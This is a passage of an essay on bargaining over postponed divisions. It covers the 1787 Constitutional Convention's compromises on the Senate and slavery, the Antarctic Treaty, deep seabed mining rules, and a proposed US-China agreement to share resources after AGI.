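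Elster uses this exchange to show the difference between arguing and bargaining. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* explains that he judges arguments by their validity, and threats and promises by their credibility. Bedford's and Morris's threats drew on what Elster calls resources that the assembly did not create, such as foreign powers and armies. Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings. In Elster's terms, a threat concerns something the speaker controls, while a warning concerns something he does not. Bedford had prepared for this by calling a foreign alliance a "natural consequence" that he did not mean as a threat.

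The delegates met in secret, partly because Madison and others thought men would change their minds more easily if they had not taken public positions. Elster accepts this, but thinks secrecy also made threats easier, since nobody outside would hear a delegate put his state's interest first. The Convention's records contain exceptionally good discussion and exceptionally hard bargaining.

The small states had a stronger source of bargaining power than a foreign ally. If the Convention failed, the Articles would remain in force, and each state would keep its equal vote. The small states' disagreement point therefore already included what they were asking for, while the large states wanted a change. *Small States and Constitution Making* attributes the small states' success to the rule of voting by states, their cohesion, their refusal to move on equality, and the credibility of their threat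 not to ratify. Some contemporaries thought it was obvious what would win them over, as in this remark from the debates, quoted in *Securing States Interests*: "Give N. Jersey an equal vote, and she will dismiss her scruples."

On July 16 the Convention voted five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, to give the states equal votes in the Senate and seats by population in the House of Representatives. The next day the large states had to decide whether to threaten to break up the Convention (Washington Monthly, 2025). They let the result stand. In the first House, Virginia had ten seats and Delaware one, but each had two senators.

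The small states also got a guarantee in Article V, which governs amendments, that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Elster counts this among the pathologies of collective decisions, because it made permanent a bargain that reflected the states' bargaining positions in the summer of 1787.

A state's threat to leave was weaker after the Convention than during it. Congress had asked the delegates only for changes to the Articles, which any single state could have blocked. The delegates ignored this instruction and wrote that approval by nine states would be enough to start the new government. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, by which time the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

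Elster recommends that constituent assemblies meet away from large cities and keep soldiers at a distance, because the king's troops and the Paris crowds both put pressure on the French assembly of 1789. Such precautions would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because the most effective threat there was to refuse to join the union, and a delegate could make that threat from anywhere.

### Whether the delegates served themselves

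The delegates bargained on behalf of their states, but the historian Charles Beard argued that their own property also shaped the Constitution. His *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) starts from Madison's view that people differ in their ability to acquire property, and that this gives them different interests. Beard searched the records for each delegate's holdings and counted at least 40 of the 55 who owned government debt, which a stronger government would be better able to repay. At least 24 had lent money at interest, and at least 15 owned slaves. He concluded that people with such property, rather than small farmers and debtors, had pushed the Constitution through.

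Most historians accepted Beard's argument until the 1950s. Then Robert Brown pointed out that many of Beard's Treasury records dated from after the Convention, and so did not prove what a delegate owned in 1787. Forrest McDonald went through the delegates and their votes and found that the delegates did not divide along the lines Beard had described.

McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984), in *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, ran what they called the first rigorous statistical test of Beard's thesis, and McGuire, an economist, later extended the work in a book. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether the delegates fell into two economic camps. McGuire and Ohsfeldt estimated how much a particular holding raised or lowered the chance that a delegate would vote for a particular clause, with his other interests and those of his constituents held constant. By this measure, a holding can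 matter even if delegates who share it often vote differently for other reasons.

Elster takes McGuire's results to show that personal interests have some explanatory power, though he thinks few people would now defend Beard's claim that they were the main motive. The method has limits that better statistics can't remove. The Convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to infer many individual votes from notes and speeches. There were only 55 delegates, and some were often absent. Slaveholding planters usually represented other slaveholding planters, so it is hard to tell whether they were voting for their own interests or their constituents'.

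For a founding, the second possibility may matter more. Conflict-of-interest rules could exclude a delegate who would profit personally, but not the interests of the state that sent him. Elster thinks these group interests largely determined the outcome, and his main examples are the Senate and the clauses on slavery.

### Seats for people held as property

To apportion House seats by population, the delegates had to decide whether to count enslaved people. Southern states wanted to count all of them. Many northern delegates wanted to count none, since enslaved people could not vote and their owners otherwise treated them as property.

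Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed counting three fifths of enslaved people toward representation, and Pinckney of South Carolina seconded him. Madison's notes, in the edition by Teaching American History, show that the fraction came from an earlier rule for dividing the costs of the common government, to which eleven states had agreed. The southern states had wanted a low count when it determined their share of the costs, but they wanted a high one now that it would bring them seats. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that property should not give its owners representation.

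The final clause used the same formula to apportion House seats and direct taxes. It added three fifths of "all other Persons" to each state's free population, without using the word slave. Congress seldom levied direct taxes, so the slaveholding states got the seats but paid little of the tax that seemed to be their side of the trade.

From 1793 each state had one representative for every 33,000 people counted under the three-fifths formula, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022). A state therefore gained one seat for every 33,000 free people or 55,000 enslaved people. Slave owners and their free neighbours chose the representative, and enslaved people had no say.

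The historian Patrick Rael estimates the effect in *A Compact for the Good of America?*. The Constitution itself set the first House from rough population estimates, and gave the southern states 30 of its 65 seats, 12 more than they would have had without the clause. The first census, in 1790, raised the gain to 14. Brewminate, a history website, gives the same gain for 1793 and a later figure that Rael does not confirm:

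| Year | Southern seats with the clause | Southern seats without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 1793 | 47 | 33 | 14 |
| 1833 | 98 | 73 | 25 |

Rael quotes a complaint from the secession crisis that allows a rough check on the size of the later gains. John Landrum, a Louisiana congressman, said that the South would have 16 more members if the rule had counted the whole population. If counting the missing two fifths would have added 16 seats, counting the three fifths added about 24.

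These gains overstate how far the clause shifted the balance between the regions. Rael also calculates that after the 1790 census the North led by 8.6% of the House with the clause, and would have led by 19.0% if only the free population had counted. In a House of 105 members, those are leads of 9 and 20 seats. Each seat that changes sides changes the lead by two, so the clause moved only five or six seats. The figure of 14 seems to come from assuming that the House would have been smaller without the clause. In a House of fixed size, the southern states would have won some of those seats back with their free population.

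### The slave trade until 1808

In August the delegates turned to the import of slaves from Africa. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could stop it. Northern trading states wanted Congress to be able to pass shipping laws by a simple majority, which the South feared would raise the cost of exporting its crops. The delegates reached a bargain under which Congress could pass shipping laws by a simple majority but could not ban the import of slaves until a fixed date.

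A committee suggested preventing Congress from banning the slave trade until 1800, and the Convention moved the date to 1808. Madison objected that twenty years would do all the harm that anyone could fear from leaving the trade open. Until 1808, the original Constitution, reprinted in the Jack Miller Center's *The Constitutional Convention*, let Congress tax imports of slaves at no more than ten dollars a person.

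Article V kept later majorities from shortening the delay by barring any amendment to the import clause before 1808, however many states agreed. It gave the same protection to a clause that tied direct taxes to the census and so kept Congress from taxing slaveholding out of existence. The three-fifths clause had no such protection and turned out not to need it.

The delay left the trade legal unless a state banned it. It was like postponing the division of the mineral field while letting A keep mining. South Carolina had closed its own trade but reopened it at the end of 1803, and traders landed roughly 40,000 enslaved people at Charleston before the deadline. Under the three-fifths clause, that was almost three quarters of the number that would give a state another seat in the House.

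In one respect the postponement worked. Congress banned the slave trade from January 1, 1808, the first day it could. Because the trade's constitutional protection expired on a set date, opponents needed only an ordinary majority, and the slaveholding states could not extend the protection without a new amendment. Elster mentions a principle of bargaining theory that helps explain the value of a date, which is that if it does not matter when people agree, it does not matter whether they agree at all. An open-ended promise to return to the slave trade would have given South Carolina a strong reason to prolong the talks.

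But slaveholders had also come to disagree among themselves. By the deadline, many Virginia planters had more slaves than they needed and were selling them further south, so they stood to gain from a ban on imports, which raised prices. The ban also did nothing about slavery itself. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births.

### From seats to laws

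The extra seats gave slaveholders more say over laws that affected their property. Rael reports that the three-fifths clause changed the result of more than 55% of recorded votes in the House during the Sixth Congress, from 1799 to 1801. He also attributes the Indian Removal Act of 1830 to southern over-representation. That law drove Native Americans off land that became cotton plantations, which needed more slaves. Slaveholders' holdings had thus given them seats that led to a law increasing those holdings.

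The clause also affected presidential elections, because each state's number of electors depends on its seats in Congress. Rael argues that Thomas Jefferson owed his victory in 1800 to Virginia's five extra electors. Jefferson won by 73 votes to 65, so those five alone did not decide the election, but the extra votes of all the slaveholding states together might have. The less visible effects may have lasted longer. Party leaders who needed southern votes gave southerners a disproportionate share of government jobs and judgeships, and southern members dominated the meetings where Jefferson's party chose its policies.

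Opponents could do little about the formula while it was in force. After the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 opened more land to slavery, William Ely, a Federalist from Massachusetts, proposed an amendment to abolish the formula, and Congress ignored him. An amendment needed two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. About half the states had slaves, and every state had an equal vote in the Senate. The small states' victory in July 1787 therefore also protected the slave states' advantage, although the delegates had divided differently in the two disputes.

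Population growth finally broke the loop, though both sides had expected it to favour the South. Before the Convention, Madison hoped that southern states would accept representation by population because they expected to have more people soon. George Mason of Virginia expected the South and West to predominate within a few years. Instead, European immigrants went mostly to the North, where industry was growing. On the eve of the Civil War, the South was still losing political power, even though a free southerner had nearly twice as much weight in choosing a president as a free northerner.

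The delegates had rejected one chance to prevent such a shift when they voted down Gerry's proposal to limit new states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied to Gerry, as Elster records, that the delegates' own children and grandchildren might live in the new states. His argument works a little like Rawls's veil, since a man who does not know where his descendants will live has a selfish reason to treat every place fairly. Mason had argued in an earlier debate that new states should be equals simply because it was right. Free states in the West later helped put the South in the minority.

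When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, slaveholding states began to secede. Senator Louis Wigfall of Texas expected the free states soon to control both houses of Congress and the Electoral College. Jefferson Davis, the president of the seceding states, wrote of escaping "the despotism of numbers". For 70 years the slaveholders had kept both their votes and their ability to leave, and they left when their votes stopped protecting them.

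The more easily holders can increase the holdings that give them votes, the less likely the voting rule is to correct itself. Slaveholders could import enslaved people until 1808 and gain new land through legislation, but they could not stop immigrants from settling in the North. If the apportionment formula had counted wealth, slaveholders could have gained more votes by reinvesting their profits, and the North might never have caught up unless it grew richer faster. The clause protecting the slave trade until 1808 was safer than the formula for those it disadvantaged, because its protection ended on a date that slaveholders could not change.

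Abolition increased the former slave states' representation after the war because they could now count every resident in full, as the Heritage Foundation's *Allocation of Representatives* explains. The Fourteenth Amendment was supposed to reduce the seats of states that kept Black men from voting, but Congress never enforced that provision. For decades, southern states gained seats by counting Black citizens whom they kept from voting.

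## Antarctica and the deep seabed: two treaties that postponed a division

The Philadelphia delegates put off any federal ban on the slave trade until a fixed date, but governments in the twentieth century twice put off dividing a large part of the planet without setting a date. In 1959 twelve of them suspended their dispute over who owned Antarctica, and it is still suspended. In 1970 the United Nations agreed that nobody owned the deep seabed. Its members took until 1982 to write rules for sharing it, and in 1994 they rewrote those rules in favour of the countries with money and technology.

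### Seven claims to one continent

Between 1908 and the 1940s Britain, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina each claimed part of Antarctica. Australia's claim is the largest, at about 42% of the continent. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* explains that some claims overlap and that other countries recognise none of them. Britain, Chile and Argentina all claim the Antarctic Peninsula, where in 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men who had come to rebuild a base. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, but each maintained that its past activities gave it a basis for doing so.

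International law made the quarrel worse. A state can acquire unowned land by occupying it, and it can weaken its own claim by not protesting a rival's occupation. So each government had a reason to build huts, run post offices and protest when others did the same. These activities had little value in themselves, but a government that stopped would have weakened its claim relative to its rivals'.

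Scientific cooperation offered a way out of the territorial dispute. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica and largely ignored the claims. The United States then invited the other eleven to negotiate a treaty. Chile's delegation included Julio Escudero, a law professor who in 1948 had proposed freezing the dispute.

### Article IV

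The treaty took up his idea in Article IV. The article's first paragraph, in the United Nations' text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), protects every signatory's position. The seven claimants give up none of their claims, and the United States and the Soviet Union keep whatever basis for a claim they had. The other three signatories, Belgium, Japan and South Africa, remain free not to recognise anyone's claim.

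Under the second paragraph of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim to sovereignty, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If another country builds a station in the sector Australia claims, Australia therefore loses nothing in law and doesn't have to build a station to protect its claim.

Suppose A and B's agreement on the mineral field included an Article IV, and during the talks A set up four camps on the field and B set up one. A judge who divided the field by occupation would give A 80 of the 100 units, but the clause requires the judge to ignore the camps. The clause has much less effect if the agreement collapses and there is no judge. If A's camps let it hold 40 units by force and B can hold only 10, the Nash formula gives the same 65 to 35 division as before.

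Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty keeps activity from becoming legal title, and other articles make it harder for a country to turn its stations into a threat. The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may help with research and supply. Any party with a vote may send observers to any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica, at any time and without permission.

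The standstill also disadvantages states that arrived later. It preserves the claims that seven states had made by 1959, whatever their basis, and bars all other states from making their own. Many of today's states were still colonies in 1959. In the 1980s Malaysia argued at the United Nations that Antarctica should belong to all humanity, as the deep seabed was supposed to, and that a club of rich countries had no right to manage it.

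### The mining ban and the year 2048

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, the parties spent six years negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, and they adopted it in 1988. For each mining area, it would have set up a committee with seats for the states that claimed the area and for the two superpowers. Thirty years of activity had not legally strengthened any state's claim, but a claim would still have given its holder a say over mining. The convention could not take effect without the claimants, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused to sign.

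The parties instead adopted the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in January 1998 and has no expiry date, though people often write that it expires in 2048. From January 2048 any state with a vote may ask for a conference to review the Protocol, but the ban continues until binding mining rules are in force. Any change the conference adopts needs ratification by three quarters of the voting states, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991. The mining rules would also have to protect the positions that Article IV preserves.

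So any one of those 26 states can keep the ban in the Protocol, but other parties can leave. If a change that the conference adopts has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and withdraw from the Protocol two years later. The earliest possible withdrawal is in 2053.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty has a similar exit. Since June 1991, any voting party has been able to request a conference to review the treaty. If the conference adopted an amendment and the voting parties failed to ratify it within two years, any party could leave on two years' notice. No party has ever requested the conference. By reopening the treaty, the claimants would risk losing their protected positions, and the other parties would risk reviving the claims.

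### Whether stations still buy influence

Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty gives the twelve original signatories a permanent vote at the treaty's meetings. A country that joins later has a vote only while it shows its interest in Antarctica through "substantial scientific research activity", such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. Poland joined in June 1961, before the treaty took effect, and got its vote in 1977, the year it opened a permanent station. China joined in 1983, opened a station in February 1985 and had a vote by that October. Today 29 of the more than 50 countries that have joined can vote.

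Gaining a vote on Antarctic measures therefore takes money that most poor countries don't have. But measures take effect only when every voting party approves them, so a country with one station has the same veto as a country with five. Any benefit from spending on more stations must come from something other than the veto.

A large presence in Antarctica probably does bring some bargaining power. A country with runways and icebreakers can inspect other countries' stations and carry their scientists, so it can ask for favours in return. It also knows the terrain. The United States runs a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, so it is present in nearly all the disputed sectors without claiming any of them. China has five stations, three of them in the sector that Australia claims. If the treaty ended, Article IV would keep China from using its years there to claim ownership,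 but its buildings, airstrips and people would still be in place.

It is hard to tell how much influence a country's spending gives it in the meetings, because they decide by consensus and no tally shows who gave way. Sixty-five years of unequal spending have not yet given any country additional territory or a larger formal say than the other voting members. That is a good result for a deferral, but it required both Article IV and a veto for every voting member.

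### From a common heritage to Part XI

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with advanced technology would soon carve up the ocean floor. Much of the interest was in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the seabed that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Two years later the General Assembly called on states not to exploit the seabed until they had agreed on a system for governing it. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it.

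The declaration of December 1970 passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, "the common heritage of mankind". No state could appropriate any of it, and an international system still to be negotiated would govern mining and share the benefits, with special attention to poor countries. Governments could support this because they understood it differently. Many developing countries took it to mean that nobody could mine until the system existed. The United States, which voted for it, held that mining remained lawful in the meantime.

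The conference that followed lasted from 1973 to 1982, and holdings changed during those years. Coastal states were already extending their control over the sea, and the conference accepted zones of up to 200 nautical miles in which they own the resources, plus seabed beyond that limit where the continental shelf is wide. This removed nearly all the known offshore oil and gas from the common heritage before any revenue from it had been shared. According to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), about 54% of the ocean's area remains under international management.

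For that remainder, Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own, and license the other to the applicant. As when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses, this procedure removes the advantage of knowing the seabed better. Part XI also obliged companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise in some cases and limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

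These terms reflected the large majority that developing countries held at the conference. The Convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, Britain and West Germany abstained, and none of the three signed.

### Mining laws as an outside option

The countries that could mine the seabed had already begun to prepare an alternative. The United States passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, and West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan had similar laws by the end of 1982. Each government licensed its own companies, and the Western governments agreed to respect one another's sites. In 1984 the United States issued four exploration licences.

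The American law did make some provision for sharing. It disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and came with a tax of 0.75% of the value of the metals. The revenue was to go into a fund from which the United States could meet its obligations under a future treaty, but the tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything.

An outside option affects a bargain only if it is worth more than staying. In the 1980s, the industrial countries' option to mine alone was worth little, because metal prices had fallen and banks did not want to finance a mine that most of the world regarded as illegal. If the threat to mine alone had been their only source of power, the majority could have ignored it.

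The industrial countries had more power because they could wait. They had enough metal from mines on land, and a deadlock did them almost no harm. They would also have paid for most of the Authority and the Enterprise, and the United States alone then paid 25% of the United Nations budget. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The Enterprise, the mining company they were about to own, had no money, technology or customers.

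Industrial countries were also under some pressure to compromise. They wanted the rest of the Convention, especially the right of their ships to pass through straits, and they wanted a single treaty that everyone accepted. But the United States announced in 1983 that it would treat most of the other provisions as existing customary law, so it could have much of what it wanted without joining.

### What changed in 1994

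The UN Secretary-General began informal talks in 1990, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The agreement was officially about how to implement Part XI, but it cancelled much of that part.

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | Agreement of 1994 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's first mine | Members lend half the cost without interest and guarantee the rest | No duty to pay; the Enterprise has to begin through joint ventures | Industrial countries |
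| Technology | Companies have to sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market or gets it through joint ventures | Mining companies |
| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies | Companies and importers of metal |
| Decisions in the 36-member Council | Large majorities or consensus, depending on the subject | Groups of members can block, including any three of the four seats for major consumers or for major investors | Industrial countries most, though developing countries also have a group |
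| Later changes | After a review, three quarters of members could change the system for everyone | This power disappears | Any country in the minority |
| Fees | $1 million a year from the start of a contract | The Council sets an annual fee once production starts | Mining companies |

Developing countries that export the same metals lost the production ceiling and were promised assistance from any surplus the Authority might have. Developing countries as a whole kept the principle of a common heritage, the ban on national claims, the reserved sites and a duty to share the benefits.

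Almost every change favoured the countries that held the capital and the technology, as the circular argument predicts. The majority had more votes in 1982, but the minority could refuse to join, and that refusal eventually had more effect than the votes. Part of the shift has another explanation. By 1994 many developing countries had lost faith in state-owned companies and production quotas, and some would have dropped the Enterprise's privileges without pressure. This explains the change in the technology rules better than the change in who can block a decision.

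The concessions also came before the states that received them had committed to joining. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined in the following years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. Although the United States had obtained a guaranteed Council seat if it joined, it stayed outside and kept its 1980 law. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), Congress meant the law as an interim measure while the Convention was under negotiation. Unlike the protection for the slave trade, the law had no end date, so the United States kept its outside option for a time when it might be worth more.

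### The outside option in use

That time came when governments began to worry about supplies of metal for batteries and weapons. In April 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14285*, which told officials to speed up licences and permits for mining beyond national jurisdiction. One of its stated aims is to "counter China's growing influence over seabed mineral resources". It also asked four departments to report on whether an international mechanism for sharing benefits was feasible. The question that the 1970 declaration left for later is therefore still open, and a single government is now considering it.

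In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, changed its rules so that companies can apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. Previously they needed the licence before they could apply for the permit. According to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the licensing process also establishes "priority of right", meaning a claim to a site ahead of later applicants. This is nearly the opposite of Article IV, because a company gains a legal advantage by acting early. Of the 24,441 comments NOAA received on its proposal, 24,156 expressed general opposition and 228 general support.

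The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, submitted the first combined application the next day. It covers 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. According to Legal 500, part of this area overlaps sites that the Authority has already assigned for exploration to the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. Those sites came from the areas reserved for developing countries. The cake-cutting rule set sites aside as intended, but the countries that received them had no mining companies of their own, and a foreign firm with a partner government could use them.

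The United States justifies its licences as an exercise of the freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Despite that headline, NOAA has not issued the second licence. In May 2026 it certified the application, which covers exploration of about 122,000 square kilometres and must next undergo an environmental review. Conservation groups sued in September because the agency published none of the material it relied on, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

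The Metals Company's application to mine is at an earlier stage than some reports suggest. According to the firm's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), the December decision is only whether to certify the application, and the firm expects the permit itself before the last quarter of 2027. A Reuters item in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), gives mid-December 2026 as the date for a decision on the permit.

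The firm's accounts also show how expensive waiting can be for a party with small reserves. It used $19.4 million of operating cash in the third quarter and had about $123 million available, including credit, enough for a little over six quarters at that rate. A state that opposes mining can wait much longer. The firm is seeking American public money to build processing plants, and if it gets any, the United States will have given it both a legal route to mining and money that helps it hold out long enough to use that route.

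Negotiators at the Authority in Kingston have still not agreed on a mining code. Under the 1994 agreement, once a member state announces that it intends to apply for a mining contract, the Council has two years to finish the rules, and after that it has to consider applications without them. Nauru made such an announcement in June 2021. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023, and members disagree about what they are now obliged to do. Everyone knew what Congress could do once the American deadline of 1808 arrived, but a deadline whose consequences are disputed puts much less pressure on the talks.

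The Authority's 2026 annual session again ended without a mining code. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that the Authority has 172 members and that more than 45 countries now support a moratorium until scientists understand the damage that mining would do. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Authority is investigating whether The Metals Company's two subsidiaries broke their contracts. How to share the benefits of mining remains unresolved 56 years after the declaration.

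Nobody has yet mined the deep sea commercially. In November 2026, the United States leased more than 31 million acres off American Samoa, inside its own waters, to the only bidder for $6 million. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reported that representatives of only two companies attended the auction. The lease allows only exploration, but it shows how cheaply an early claim can sell when few firms are able to bid.

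### Why one deferral held better

The simplest explanation for why the standstill held is that nobody could make money from Antarctica's minerals. The parties' response to fishing supports this. After fleets began to catch krill and fish in the Southern Ocean, the parties agreed in 1980 on a convention that limits catches without reserving a share for the claimants. Governments seem able to put off dividing a resource while it is worthless, but to need some decision once it becomes valuable.

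But nobody has made money from nodules either. The two cases differed at most in what governments expected, and in the 1970s and 1980s governments also hoped for Antarctic oil. Those hopes led first to the mining convention and then to a ban, while hopes for nodules led to rival licences. Low value may be necessary for a long deferral, but it does not explain the different outcomes.

The Cold War better explains how the Antarctic Treaty began. Each superpower feared that the other would put weapons on the continent, neither recognised the territorial claims there, and neither could expect to win a scramble for territory. Their rivalry gave the smaller parties a treaty with inspections and a veto. On the seabed the superpowers were on the same side, since both had the technology and both passed mining laws. The balance between them protected weaker parties only where the superpowers disagreed.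 But the Antarctic Treaty has outlived the Soviet Union by 35 years, so something else must be keeping it in place now.

The Law of the Sea Convention has a clause comparable to Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. No state may claim any part of the international seabed, and members may not recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes outside the Convention's rules. The clause is weaker than Article IV because the United States, the country best placed to ignore it, voted against the Convention and never joined, whereas the Antarctic Treaty began with all twelve countries that were active on the continent, none of which had been outvoted on its terms.

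The other weakness is that a company can mine nodules without others accepting its title, whereas a country that wants to own part of Antarctica needs that acceptance, which Article IV withholds. The company needs only to lift the nodules, process them and find a buyer. If the United States will process and buy the metal, the company will lose some customers and partners because 172 members refuse to recognise its rights, but their refusal won't stop it from mining.

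The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has the same gap. It bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by any means, but governments disagree about whether a company may keep what it extracts there. A rule for space like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would stop a mining base from becoming territory, but the base's owner could still use the metal and energy to build more bases. MacAskill's proposed delay on large-scale extraction is meant to prevent this growth.

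## A United States-China agreement before either side knows who will lead

The Antarctic Treaty's founders could leave ownership unsettled partly because neither superpower expected to win a scramble for the continent. Governments may be just as unsure today whether the United States or China will lead after AGI, but either country could soon pull ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while that question is open, just as a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning only before it strikes. The paper examines what people could lose by waiting until they know more, as MacAskill recommends.

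### What the race is worth to each side

The paper's main example is a deal to share future resources. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both believe the United States will win with probability $p$. Both care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Forethought represents this with the utility function $\log_{10}(r)$, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit.

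The United States therefore expects a utility of $4p$ from the race, and China expects $4(1-p)$. A guaranteed amount is exactly as good as the race if its logarithm equals that expected utility, so the amounts are

$$10^{4p} \text{ for the United States and } 10^{4(1-p)} \text{ for China.}$$

At even odds, both amounts are $10^2 = 100$ units. Each side would prefer 101 units for certain to an even chance of 10,000. An equal split would give each side 5,000.

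The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its guaranteed equivalent of the race:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}.$$

The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 if it has a 99% chance. The last two columns of the table extend Forethought's example to show what the trailing side might get. One gives each side its guaranteed equivalent plus half the surplus. The other uses Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Nash's rule gives the trailing side less, because even a few hundred units would raise its utility so much that it would find them hard to refuse.

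| Leading side's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the trailing side would accept | Surplus | Trailing side's share, surplus split evenly | Trailing side's share, Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 4,211 | about 2,150 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 3,011 | about 1,150 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 440 | about 150 |

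These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic in resources. If utility were the square root of resources, the race would be worth 2,550 units to each side at even odds, and the surplus would fall to about 4,900. If each unit were worth the same however many a side already had, there would be no surplus. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich probably has utility closer to the logarithm, while one that wants to spread its way of life to as many stars as possible may value each extra unit almost as much as the last, which would leave little surplus.

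The two sides' beliefs about their chances of winning also have to be roughly compatible. If each thinks it has a 90% chance, together they would demand 7,962 units, which still leaves room for a deal. If each is more than 92.5% sure, no division can satisfy both. Forethought also assumes that both expect someone to win outright if there is no deal. Officials who doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible would have much less reason to insure against one.

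### The cost of waiting

Forethought argues that delay hurts the trailing side, even though its luck could turn. If both sides respond sensibly to the same evidence, their estimate of the odds today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equally large move towards them increases it, so delay reduces the surplus on average.

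Suppose the leader has an 80% chance now, and that in a year that chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The surplus is 8,409 units today. It would be 9,353 at 70% and 6,016 at 90%, for an average of 7,685.

With the surplus split evenly, the trailing side could have 4,211 units today. If it waits, it will get either 4,692 or 3,011, which is worth only 3,759 guaranteed units to it because it dislikes risk. The leader could have 5,789 today, but waiting is worth 6,091 to it. So the leader gains about 300 by waiting, while the trailing side loses about 450. If the trailing side gave the leader an extra 400 units to sign now, both would be better off than if they waited. Forethought concludes that the two powers should prefer an early deal whatever the odds, if they can agree on this kind of side payment.

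The argument is much weaker against short delays. If the odds move from 50:50 to 60:40, the surplus falls by less than 1%. The trailing side's share falls from 5,000 to 4,894 if the two sides split the surplus evenly, or to about 4,060 under Nash's rule. A month-long convention of the kind MacAskill proposes would therefore do little harm unless the odds were changing very fast, but waiting until the leader is nearly certain to win would leave the trailing side with almost nothing.

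### Real but partial ignorance

Forethought compares these deals to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, as Harsanyi and Rawls imagined. Two governments that did not know which of them would win could sign an actual treaty, which would avoid Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. If each had an even chance of winning, Harsanyi's reasoning and Rawls's would both support an equal split on the logarithmic assumption.

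At other odds the veil is partial, as Forethought acknowledges, because each government knows its own chance of winning, which depends on the chips, laboratories and power stations it has now. At 90:10 the trailing side gets between 1,150 and 3,011 units, depending on the bargaining rule, compared with 5,000 under complete ignorance. Holdings therefore still influence the division in an early deal, but they are today's holdings rather than tomorrow's, which helps the weaker side if the gap is about to widen.

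Forethought also wants a deal for reasons that do not depend on either government's interests. One autocrat could impose narrow values on the whole future and leave people nowhere else to go. With two systems, people could compare them, and the systems could trade with each other.

### Keeping the agreement after one side can win

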